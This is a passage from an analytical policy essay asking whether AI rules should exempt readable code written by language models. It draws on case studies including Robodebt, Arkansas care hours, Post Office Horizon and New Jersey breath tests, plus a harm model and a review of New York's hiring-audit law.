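Some of the advantage remains, since someone can still trace a refusal through the code when a tenant appeals. But the city no longer has a person who understands the rules before they affect anyone.

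A model's rejection of code is also easier to check than its approval. Of the 232 reviews in which Shen and colleagues' models rejected a repair, 216 included a way to reproduce the problem, such as an input and the wrong result it produced. Anyone can run that input without trusting the model. An exemption would depend on approvals, which offer no such evidence. The city would learn only that the model found nothing it rated as serious.

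A model may even approve code because it looks familiar. Opus had seen many of the official Django repairs in its training data. When its review drew on memory of the official repair, it accepted 71% of wrong repairs, compared with 46% otherwise. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have compared the repair under review with the one it remembered rather than with the request, though these repairs may have been harder to judge.

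Tests and proofs can avoid this problem because people can check them without knowing how the model produced them. A model could draft a list of 20 sample applicants and the result each should get, and an official could then read the list, correct it and run the program on it. Separate software can verify a formal proof that a model wrote, as long as that software is sound and the proof concerns the right requirement. In both cases people have to read only the requirement, which is usually much shorter than the code.

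Tests can't replace reading the code if the model also chooses the requirements. If the city asked the model that invented the eight-point penalty to test the rent-aid program, it would probably write a test confirming that the program subtracts eight points for an employment gap. The program would pass, but the city would learn only that it correctly applies the model's own rule.

### Ways to read less

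Another reply is that nobody needs to read all 20,000 lines of a benefits program. Most of them display forms, store records and print letters. If 200 lines decide who gets aid, reading those takes half an hour, compared with 50 hours for the whole program.

This could save a lot of work, provided the other 19,800 lines cannot change the outcome. If the code that reads the form records a blank field for dependants as zero, a family with three children loses 15 points even though the scoring rule is correct. Bun had a fault in similarly routine code that stores long file names, where Claude had left a temporary value of 64 instead of the original 2,048. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. Reviewing only the decision logic is safer when that logic accepts a short list of checked inputs and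 no later step can alter its result.

A law could also limit an exemption to short programs. The Cisco study suggests a cap of 200 to 400 lines, about as much as one person can review in a sitting. Developers could easily get around it by splitting one program into ten or moving the rules from the code into a data table. Line counts are also a poor measure of difficulty, since ten yes-or-no conditions fit on ten lines but allow 1,024 combinations. Developers would find it harder to evade a cap on the number of paths through everything that contributes to a decision. Programs that apply complicated benefits rules would exceed that cap and remain subject to AI rules.

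Approved templates reduce the reading further, because the organisation reviews each template once and reuses it. Trooskens and colleagues limit the model to writing functions of 20 to 50 lines inside pre-tested code, and a reviewer can read 50 lines in under eight minutes. But 1,000 such functions could total 50,000 lines and take 125 hours to read, and someone would also have to check how they work together.

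Software teams usually review each change instead of the whole program, as Cisco's developers did. If someone lowered the cut-off in the rent-aid program from 35 to 30, a reviewer could read the one altered digit in seconds. But the change would affect the outcome for nine of the 550 possible input combinations, and the reviewer would have to know the rest of the formula to work out which ones.

### Programs that a model keeps rewriting

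Reviewing changes works well only if each version keeps most of the previous one. A model that writes the rent-aid program afresh might produce this:

```
score = 2 × months of arrears
      + dependants
      − 1.6 if the applicant has an employment gap over six months

grant aid if score is 7 or more
```

The model has divided the whole formula by five, so every number is new but every applicant gets the same result as before. If the model instead changes "over six months" to "six months or more", the edit looks trivial, but an applicant with a gap of exactly six months now loses eight points. A tool that compares the text would flag the harmless rewrite far more prominently than the harmful edit.

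This program is small enough that the city can instead run both versions on every possible application and list those with different outcomes. The applications must give the length of the gap in months, because a form that records only whether an applicant has a long gap would hide the change.

Large programs have too many possible inputs for this, and they can change faster than anyone can read them. Sumner counted 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes) during Bun's translation. Piirainen, a critic of the project, reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun's bot made about 15,800 commits in a later month, compared with Sumner's 790. At that pace, the bot would make about 5,800 more commits in the 11 days it would take 15 people to read the code once. Lockwood (2026), also a critic, found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the bot's proposed changes awaiting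 a decision rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. The growing queue suggests that the team does not accept everything the bot proposes, but also that proposals arrive faster than anyone deals with them.

A review applies only to the version reviewed. If the city examined its program in January and a model rewrote it in March to handle a new form, the January review would not cover the new rules. Reviewing a four-line formula again before each launch takes little effort. The city can also avoid repeat reviews by leaving the program unchanged, and the savings Trooskens and colleagues measured come from running the same program many times.

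Frequent rewriting also weakens the distinction between fixed code and an opaque model. A city could, in principle, have a model write a new scoring program for every applicant. Even if each program were fixed and short enough to read in a minute, the model would in effect decide every case.

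## What happened with readable decision software in the past

The city's rent-aid formula has only four lines, so nobody could blame a missed fault on its length. But someone still has to notice a fault and get it corrected. Governments and companies ran software with readable rules for decades before language models could write such software, and inquiries and courts have documented how some of it went wrong.

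### Robodebt's one-line rule

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government ran a debt-recovery scheme that the public came to call Robodebt. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, the Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year:

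```
assumed income per fortnight = yearly income in tax records ÷ 26
```

Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so the averaging rule failed for anyone with uneven work. Suppose a cook earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging over the year assigns the cook A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without pay. The cook therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 and receives a debt notice.

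The flaw in Robodebt, its use of income averaging, could be found without the source code. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet it continued for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that oversight agencies held several inquiries in that time and that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the method.

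The Robodebt scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019. Estimates of the harm differ, partly because they count different things. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while Mortgage Business reports that A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from a later government that had campaigned for the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

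A reviewer who checked the averaging program against the department's instructions would probably have approved it, because the arithmetic did what the department wanted. The fault was in the rule. The commission's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" as a way to determine entitlement. A reviewer would have had to compare the rule with benefits law to find the problem, then persuade the department to act. According to The New Daily, the inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

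### Care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help at home an elderly or disabled person on Medicaid needed. Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which used a standard assessment of each person's needs. The program served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018).

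Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for people who sued the state, told the radio station KHOZ that about half of those eligible lost hours. The plaintiffs claimed that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Justia's summary of a ruling by the state's Supreme Court. They also alleged that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments, according to the legal database Midpage. The court agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing their hours.

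The plaintiffs say the state's public notice never specifically mentioned the algorithm, so few of the people affected could have asked to inspect it before it took effect. They learned about it when their hours fell. In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016). In May 2018, more than two years after the switch, a state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for it.

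Both rulings concerned how the state had introduced the algorithm. A court could therefore stop the program without deciding whether its formula gave people the right number of hours, and the state could bring it back by following the correct procedure.

Stopping it also left the state without an approved alternative. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid refused to let nurses set the hours again because it would not approve a subjective method "such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The department obtained an emergency rule instead. The state's Supreme Court later overturned a contempt order against the department, although the chief justice wrote in dissent that the department appeared to have gotten around the judge's ban. A city that replaced its caseworkers with the rent-aid program could face a similar problem if a court ordered it to switch the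 program off.

### Horizon's known defects

Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting system for Britain's Post Office. Horizon calculated how much money and stock each branch should have, and the Post Office held branch operators liable for any shortfall. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system's 1999 launch that it could show losses that had never happened. The Post Office nevertheless maintained for years that the data were always accurate, and it used them to prosecute operators for theft, fraud and false accounting.

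The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry's chair could not make a definite finding, but he considers the connection a real possibility.

Fujitsu's programmers could read the code, and some were alarmed by it. David McDonnell joined the team that wrote the branch software as its deputy manager in 1998. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *16 November 2022* (2022), he testified that the team had no design documents, agreed standards or review by colleagues. He thought three or four of its eight developers were unable to write professional code. He also testified that people throughout the company knew about several thousand outstanding bugs.

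That August, McDonnell and others began a five-week effort to clear the backlog. They closed 166 reported faults, but 165 were still open at the end, and managers had meanwhile moved some of the staff to new features. The team's report warned of serious deficiencies in the code and its design, and McDonnell wanted the company to rewrite the part that produced branch accounts. Computer Weekly's *Team working on controversial Post Office Horizon EPOSS software was the joke* reports that he could not persuade Fujitsu's former chief architect to support a rewrite. Three programmers from Fujitsu in Japan also spent two or three days examining the code, but McDonnell never heard their conclusions.

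Technical writers produced Horizon's design documents by reading the finished code and describing what it did. McDonnell saw no value in checking the code against such a document: "It's never going to be wrong because you've read the code and it matches." A specification that a language model derived from the rent-aid program would be no more useful for checking it.

The High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 entries. At least five had no effect on branch accounts. One bug that did affect them appeared in 2000 and, in the judge's view, had effects until 2010. Another entry covers faults that programmers introduced while fixing earlier ones.

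Operators began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived, but they could see only its results. In 2010 the Post Office commissioned an internal review. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health*, the review was meant to reassure people and ignored the system's problems. The Independent reports that the review's author denied that it was a whitewash but conceded to the inquiry that it had been a chance to discover the flaws a decade earlier. The faults became public record only after about 555 claimants won their case against the Post Office in 2019, 20 years after the launch.

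Repairing the harm has taken years more. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports about £1.44 billion in compensation by the end of January 2026, with 1,528 people still waiting for an offer. The government has quashed 611 convictions under a law passed in 2024.

Unlike the rent-aid program, Horizon was very large and did not itself decide whom to prosecute. Before the launch, qualified people had read its code, recognised that it was unfit for use and written this down, so the usual explanation for missed faults, that nobody had read the code, does not apply.

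### A breath test under independent review

In New Jersey, by contrast, independent experts examined the code of a breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110, and a court acted on what they found. The machine estimates a driver's blood alcohol, and a reading of 0.08% or more is enough on its own to prove drunk driving. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes what happened after twenty defendants challenged the machine.

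The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. A retired judge held four months of hearings without the code and concluded that the machine was generally reliable, mainly because it gave correct readings for samples of known strength. Draeger then joined the case, and the court ordered a review of the code. The two sides could not agree on a reviewer, so each hired its own software company. The companies' reports disagreed, which led to ten more days of testimony and two days of closing arguments. The final decision came more than two years after the January 2006 order that suspended many first offenders' sentences.

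Draeger's own expert found the most serious programming error. The machine takes two readings from each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell, and normally needs two breaths. If the results disagree too much, it asks for a third. An invented driver might produce these readings:

```
breath 1   infrared 0.110   fuel cell 0.111
breath 2   infrared 0.080   fuel cell 0.079
breath 3   infrared 0.083   fuel cell 0.082
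```

The second and third breaths agree, so the machine should report their lowest reading, 0.079. It drops the third decimal place, which gives 0.07, below the limit. But the program had reserved space for only four readings, and storing six corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. The machine would then use the next lowest reading, 0.080, and report 0.08, enough for a conviction.

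Tests with known samples could easily miss this error, because it affected only drivers who gave a third breath, and only if the corrupted reading was the lowest. The court estimated that up to 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath, but did not establish how many had received a wrong result.

The state had also doubled the difference it allowed between readings, which made third breaths much rarer and so helped hide the programming error. In one of the court's examples, a driver's four readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. The acceptable range around their average is 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading should invalidate the result, but the machine would have accepted it. This part of the program worked as the state's forensic laboratory intended, and the court could reject it only because there was a scientific standard for how closely readings should agree. The city has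 no such standard for the eight-point penalty.

Both software companies missed an important correction in the program, which sometimes raises the reading because the fuel cell reads too low as it ages. The court learned of the correction only when the programmer responsible for the code mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The court found it scientifically sound and was reassured by the machine's accurate results on known samples. It gave less weight to the defence expert's claim to have found thousands of programming errors, which it treated as matters of style or theory.

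The court allowed prosecutors to use the machine with conditions. It ordered the state to correct the storage error, restore the original limit on disagreement and switch a disabled error detector back on. In pending cases, prosecutors had to recalculate results from the individual readings, which the machine had printed correctly, and drop any that exceeded the limit. The court also required the state to recalibrate each machine twice a year, print the software version on every report and give detailed public notice of future changes.

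Ten years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court found that the state had calibrated machines without a thermometer whose accuracy it could trace to the national standard, and that this undermined their results. No review of the source code could have found that fault, because it was in the calibration procedure.

### Five conditions for inspection to work

In these cases, inspection led to a correction only when people had access to the rule, the expertise to understand it, a reason to look, a standard to judge it against, and the power to force a change.

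| Condition | Robodebt | Arkansas | Horizon | Breath test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Critics knew the rule by 2016 | The state's notice allegedly failed to mention the algorithm | Fujitsu's programmers had the code, but branch operators did not | The manufacturer refused until 2007 |
| Expertise | Simple arithmetic and some knowledge of benefits law | Legal-aid lawyers could challenge the procedure | Qualified programmers inside Fujitsu | Two software companies, plus the original programmer |
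| Reason to look | Debt notices | Sudden cuts in care | Complaints from the start | Drivers facing conviction |
| Standard | Benefits law | Law on public notice | Design documents copied from the code | Known samples and a limit on disagreement |
| Power | Federal Court, 2019 | State judge, 2018, but with no approved alternative | High Court, 2019 | State Supreme Court, 2008 |

In the Horizon case, access to the code, expertise, motive and power were split among different groups. Programmers had access and expertise but could not make the company rewrite the software. Branch operators had strong reason to inspect the code but could not see it. The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting at any time but instead defended the data. By 2016, critics of Robodebt had almost everything they needed except the power to stop the scheme.

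The New Jersey defendants gained access because prosecutors could not rely on the machine's results unless the court accepted them, and the judge who held the hearings could count Draeger's secrecy against the machine. A tenant who loses rent aid has no such leverage unless the law provides it.

The case for an exemption depends mostly on access. Short, readable code also reduces the expertise a reviewer needs, but it does not meet the other three conditions. Monitoring, documentation and human oversight could help meet them, but an exemption would remove the duty to provide these safeguards.

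Model-written code also has no programmers to question about how it was written, and such people proved useful in two of these cases. McDonnell could tell the inquiry how his team had worked, and Draeger's programmer could explain a correction that two professional reviews had missed. Nobody at the city could explain the eight-point penalty in the same way, and the model's explanation might not be reliable. Saved prompts and drafts would help, but they would show only what the city asked for and what the model returned.

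Four cases cannot show how often readable software causes harm. Inquiries and appeal courts examine systems that have failed or been challenged, so a program whose faults a colleague caught early leaves no such record. People also chose the rules in all four systems, so the cases provide no direct evidence about a model's mistakes. A comparison with opaque models would require error rates for both kinds of system on the same decisions, which these cases don't provide. They do show that readable code is not enough to ensure that people correct its faults.

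Supporters of an exemption can still take some encouragement from these cases, because knowing the rule made the damage easier to repair. Australia's government could identify the debts that were based on averaging, and it reduced all of them to zero in 2020. New Jersey's court could attach a worksheet to its order so that prosecutors could recalculate each driver's result by hand. With an opaque model, officials could have cancelled the decisions or run a new model, but they could not have traced each wrong result to a particular step and corrected only that step.

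## How an exemption changes total risk

Readable rules make wrong decisions easier to repair, but an exemption also affects how many wrong decisions are made, depending on how organisations respond to it.

Suppose the city had first sent every rent-aid application to an opaque model. Because AI duties applied, the city tested the model on realistic cases, kept records and trained caseworkers to overturn bad refusals. In March the model turned down a tenant. In April the city replaced the model with a program that copies its decisions, and the tenant reapplied with the same facts and was refused again. Under an exemption for fixed code, the city could have dropped the tests, records and training when it switched to the program. The displacement objection is that an exemption can remove a decision about a person from the rules even when the decision stays the same.

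### Turning a model's decisions into code

The simplest way to make the switch is to ask a language model to write the rules, as the city did in the original example. If the model tends to count employment gaps against people, that tendency then affects every applicant through one line of the formula instead of through thousands of separate answers. The code may decide some cases differently from the model, because a model that reads whole applications can respond to facts the formula leaves out.

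A city that already has a trained model can copy it more closely. An algorithm records the model's answers to thousands of applications, then builds a decision tree that predicts them. Rudin's objection to simple models that explain an opaque one does not apply here, because the tree replaces the model. But the tree reproduces the model's faults and adds others. If its answers match the model's 95% of the time, 500 of every 10,000 applicants get a different result, and without records of who needed aid, nobody can tell which result was right. The European definition of AI probably still covers such a tree, because data determined its questions. But a programmer could retype those questions as ordinary code, and nothing in the new file would show that they came from data.

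A lookup table can copy the model exactly. If the model's only inputs are the three facts in the rent-aid formula, there are 550 possible applications. The city could run the model once on each and save the answers. A program could then look up each applicant's row without calling the model, and it would give the same answer every time. Anyone can read the table, but it contains no reasons, so it explains a refusal no better than the model did. Ten more yes-or-no questions on the form would raise the number of rows to 563,200.

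Banks have long done something similar with credit scorecards. Poretschkin and Naeven fitted a logistic regression to borrowers' records, then rescaled the result so that every 20 points doubles the estimated odds that someone will repay. In their semi-automated card, a borrower with one payment 30 to 59 days late scores 21 points less than a borrower with none, which roughly halves the estimated odds. A clerk could add up the score on paper without running the regression, but the regression's estimates still determine the points.

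Even a neural network can become code in the formal sense, because it consists of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons. A programmer can write its parameters into the program as constants. Here is an invented network for rent aid, small enough to print, in which *gap* is 1 for a long employment gap and 0 otherwise:

```
u = max(0, 0.9 × arrears − 0.4 × dependants + 1.7 × gap − 2.1)
v = max(0, 0.3 × arrears + 1.1 × dependants − 0.8 × gap − 0.6)

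grant aid if 1.3 × v − 0.6 × u is above 1
```

An applicant with one dependant, no gap and three months of arrears scores 1.70 and receives aid. With eight months of arrears, the same applicant scores 0.95 and receives nothing. This formula can penalise someone for falling further behind, which the original rent-aid formula can never do. A reader could easily miss this because *u* and *v* do not stand for anything a caseworker would recognise. A network with 50 inputs and two layers of 100 units, which is small by current standards, would need 15,301 such constants. Google's engineers did something comparable when they compiled a learned model into Borg.

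A law that exempted all "code" would therefore exempt neural networks too. Denying the exemption to programs that call a learned model might not help, since a developer could argue that the network above is part of the program, not a separate model that it calls. A limit on the number of constants would exclude large networks, but it would also exclude a long, clear tax table.

A regulator would do better to define readability by what readers can do. It could give independent readers the code and an invented applicant, change one fact about the applicant, and ask the readers to predict and explain the new result. Most people could do this with the rent-aid formula. With the lookup table they could find the result but not explain it, and with the network they would probably struggle to do either. Such a test would take more effort than counting lines, and someone would have to decide how much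 training the readers should have.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply while its substance stays the same. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI systems?* that the European AI Act could allow it. They argue that the Act's inference test is too vague to classify real systems, and that technically simpler software can still have high-risk outcomes.

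One example is COMPAS, an arrest-prediction tool that, according to Rudin, experts designed without machine learning. If AI rules covered systems according to their technique, COMPAS might therefore avoid duties that would apply to a neural network doing the same job. But a defendant whom a judge keeps in custody because of a wrong score is harmed just as much whichever kind of tool produced it.

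Meinel and colleagues consider arbitrage a particular danger when a rule-based system includes results from statistical or machine-learning methods, as a scorecard or a retyped decision tree does. They would give less weight to technical complexity and more to whether people have only "limited controllability" over a system.

Language models make this kind of arbitrage cheaper. A company that wanted to replace a trained model with rules used to need programmers and specialists, who could cost more than complying with the law. Now it can ask a language model for the rules and have a program the same day.

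The company may switch to save money rather than to avoid the law. Fixed code costs so much less to run than a model that many organisations will switch even without an exemption, and some may not notice that their duties have ended.

Meinel and colleagues describe a possible effect, and there is not yet evidence from the European rules to confirm or refute it. The duties for high-risk uses have not begun, so organisations have had little to avoid.

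### How an exemption could reduce harm

The same incentive can help tenants. If companies replace opaque models with short programs to escape the duties, more decisions will come from rules that applicants can check and lawyers can challenge. Governments use the same method when they tax cleaner cars less, rewarding people for choosing the less harmful product instead of regulating every journey.

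Rudin's work gives this argument some support. A court that replaced COMPAS with the three short rules for predicting arrest would lose little accuracy, and its predictions would be much easier to understand. Developers often choose complex models out of habit or because they are easier to sell, and an exemption would give them a reason to try simpler ones.

But the replacement has to be simpler and roughly as accurate, and fixed text patterns did far worse than a language model at reading messy invoices. A benefits office that used such patterns to read tenants' letters would refuse many people because of misread facts, even though every refusal would be traceable. Developers would benefit from the exemption as much for that switch as for replacing COMPAS with three rules, unless the exemption also required them to compare the accuracy of the old and new systems.

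### Both effects in one inequality

Adding an exemption for code to a law that covers both models and code can change total harm through three groups of systems. Of *N* systems that run on regulated models, a share *s* switches to exempt code because of the exemption. Another *m* systems already use code and are no longer subject to the law's duties. Organisations also build *n* new code systems that they would not have built if the duties applied. Systems that keep using models cause the same harm as before, so they can be left out of the comparison.

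Let *h_m* be the expected harm from one regulated model, *h_c* from one exempt code system and *h_r* from one regulated code system.

| Systems | Harm without the exemption | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that switch to code | sN × h_m | sN × h_c |
| Existing code that loses its duties | m × h_r | m × h_c |
| New code systems | 0 | n × h_c |

Total harm falls only if

```
sN(h_m − h_c)  >  m(h_c − h_r) + n × h_c
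```

The left side is the harm that organisations avoid by giving up opaque models. The right side is the harm from dropping duties on existing code, plus the harm from new systems. The numbers below are invented and measure harm in wrongful refusals per system per year. The two cases differ only in how much harm exempt code does.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated models (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
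| Share that switches (s) | 30% | 30% |
| Code systems that lose duties (m) | 400 | 400 |
| New code systems (n) | 100 | 100 |
| Harm per regulated model (h_m) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm per regulated code system (h_r) | 3 | 3 |
| Harm per exempt code system (h_c) | 4 | 6 |
| Harm avoided | 300 × 6 = 1,800 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 |
| Harm added | 400 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 800 | 400 × 3 + 100 × 6 = 1,800 |
| Result | 1,000 fewer wrongful refusals | 600 more |

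With these numbers, the exemption does more harm than good if exempt code causes more than 5.25 wrongful refusals per system. This happens in case B, even though exempt code is still much safer than the models it replaces, because the exemption also removes duties from 400 systems that were already code.

The share *s* should include only organisations that switch *because of* the exemption. Suppose that in case A, half of the 300 switching systems would have moved to code anyway to save money. Without the exemption, those 150 would have become regulated code, so they belong in *m*. The harm avoided falls to 150 × 6 = 900, while the harm added rises to 550 × 1 + 100 × 4 = 950. This makes case A slightly unfavourable, even though the programs are the same. As code becomes cheaper, more organisations would switch without an exemption, so the exemption accounts for less of the switching.

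The inequality counts the harm from the 100 new systems but not their benefits. Some might get aid to tenants in a day instead of a month, or replace caseworkers who make more mistakes. The inequality also relies on averages, which can hide rare disasters. Robodebt alone wrongfully took money from more than 30 times as many people as are wrongfully refused aid in either invented case.

Nobody appears to have measured any of these quantities for real systems. The studies of generated code count biased or faulty programs, not the people they harm, and no one has tracked how many organisations move from models to code because of a scope rule. The difference between *h_c* and *h_r* would be the easiest to measure. A government planning duties for benefits programs could first impose them in a random half of its offices, then compare how many refusals each half had to reverse.

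### How employers responded to a narrow law in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 covers only a narrow set of automated tools used in hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use these tools to have an independent auditor compare each tool's results by sex and race every year. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights in order to improve the accuracy of a prediction or classification. Coverage also depends on whether the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

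*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not cover a formula whose weights a manager sets by hand, even if the manager intends to discriminate. A hiring formula from a language model is harder to classify. A computer set its weights, but it had no record of past hires to learn from, so it is doubtful that it set them to improve accuracy.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom audit these tools or prepare companies for audits. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Civil society groups had warned that the wording about use would let employers declare themselves out of scope, while industry groups asked the city to keep it. Auditors earn more under a broad law, so they have a financial interest in this criticism, but other evidence also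 supports it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

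These figures do not establish that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no automated tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is out of scope. It may also have paid for an audit and kept it private, because bad results could help someone sue for discrimination. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The study also has limits. Its sample consists largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

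The audits that employers did publish may give too favourable a picture. Only nine of 386 comparisons between groups fell below 80%, the rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination. But auditors had told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market would fall below it, and that some clients had declined to publish their results.

More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 from the law's first 16 months, still few for a city with many thousands of employers.

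In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible.

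All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review could find faults in those audits but not an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's department told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, so it has little chance of finding widespread non-compliance if it exists.

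New York's experience is only indirect evidence about an exemption for fixed code. Nobody has documented an employer there rewriting a model as code to escape the law, and much of the employers' freedom came from the law's wording about how they use a tool, not how it works. But such an exemption would create a similar problem, because applicants see only a score and cannot tell whether it came from a model, from exempt code or from code that should not be exempt. If organisations classify their own systems and nobody checks, they will decide what the exemption covers.

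The same evidence gives some support to an exemption. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that a way out of the law may encourage employers to rely less on such tools, although nobody knows whether the human decisions that replace them discriminate more or less. And if authorities barely enforce the duties, regulated code may cause almost as much harm as exempt code. In the inequality, *h_c* − *h_r* would then be close to zero, and removing the duties would add little harm, though a city could also respond by enforcing them.

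### Laws that apply whatever the technique

Exempt code would still have to comply with laws that do not mention AI. The most important in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

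None of this depends on whether the software learned anything. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that a German credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Before the ruling, the agency could argue that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. If a contractor ran the rent-aid program and caseworkers almost always followed its score, the score would probably also count as an automated decision.

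The court went further in February 2025, in a case about the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people affected by an automated decision have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind it, and that sending them a complex formula is not enough. So even if a programmer can read the code, someone still has to explain it to the tenant.

Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker genuinely reconsiders each application, even if the formula is badly wrong. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so its exact conditions may change.

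Discrimination law also covers simple software. According to *Null Compliance*, the first American settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. A program can do that with one line of code. The employer, iTutorGroup, agreed to pay $365,000.

Rules that only look neutral are harder to challenge. Under EU law, such a rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The eight-point penalty could meet that test if more women than men have long gaps in work. However, EU law on sex equality covers fewer public benefits than EU law on race, so a tenant might have to rely on national law. The tenant would also need figures on how men and women fare under the formula, which an exempt city might never have collected. In the United States, an executive order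 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, so people depend more on bringing their own lawsuits.

Two newer EU laws apply to software in general but would do little for a tenant who was refused rent aid. The Product Liability Directive, which governments must apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so the tenant could not use it to recover the aid.

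The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers had to report vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act is unlikely to cover a program that the city writes only for its own use. Even if it did, a secure program would comply even when it deducted eight points from the wrong people.

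### Duties without a substitute

The table compares the European AI duties with the nearest requirement that would still apply to the rent-aid program if it were exempt.

| AI duty | Nearest substitute | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | GDPR impact assessment before high-risk use of personal data | A process that keeps reducing risks throughout the program's life |
| Data governance | None for test data | Tests on applications that resemble the real ones |
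| Documentation | GDPR records of how an organisation uses personal data | An account of who chose the weights and why |
| Logging | None that is specific; the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance | A trail from each refusal back to its inputs |
| Information for users | None | Known limits and error rates for caseworkers |
| Human oversight | GDPR right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions | Someone with the task of watching the program as a whole |
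| Accuracy | GDPR duty to keep personal data accurate | A measure of how often the decisions are wrong |
| Robustness and security | GDPR security rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act for software on the market | Tests of what happens when a field is blank |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Reports of data breaches and exploited vulnerabilities | Reports of wrongful refusals |

The largest gaps concern how well the program works. No other law in the table would require the city to test the formula on realistic applications, measure how often it refuses people in real need, or report a pattern of wrongful refusals, and reading the code cannot substitute for any of these.

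Apart from the impact assessment and the security rules, most of the substitutes also help only after someone has lost aid, suspected the program and complained. A public authority usually has to give reasons for a refusal and defend it in court if the tenant appeals, but Robodebt continued for years while people won individual appeals against its averaging rule.

### Whether the definition matters in practice

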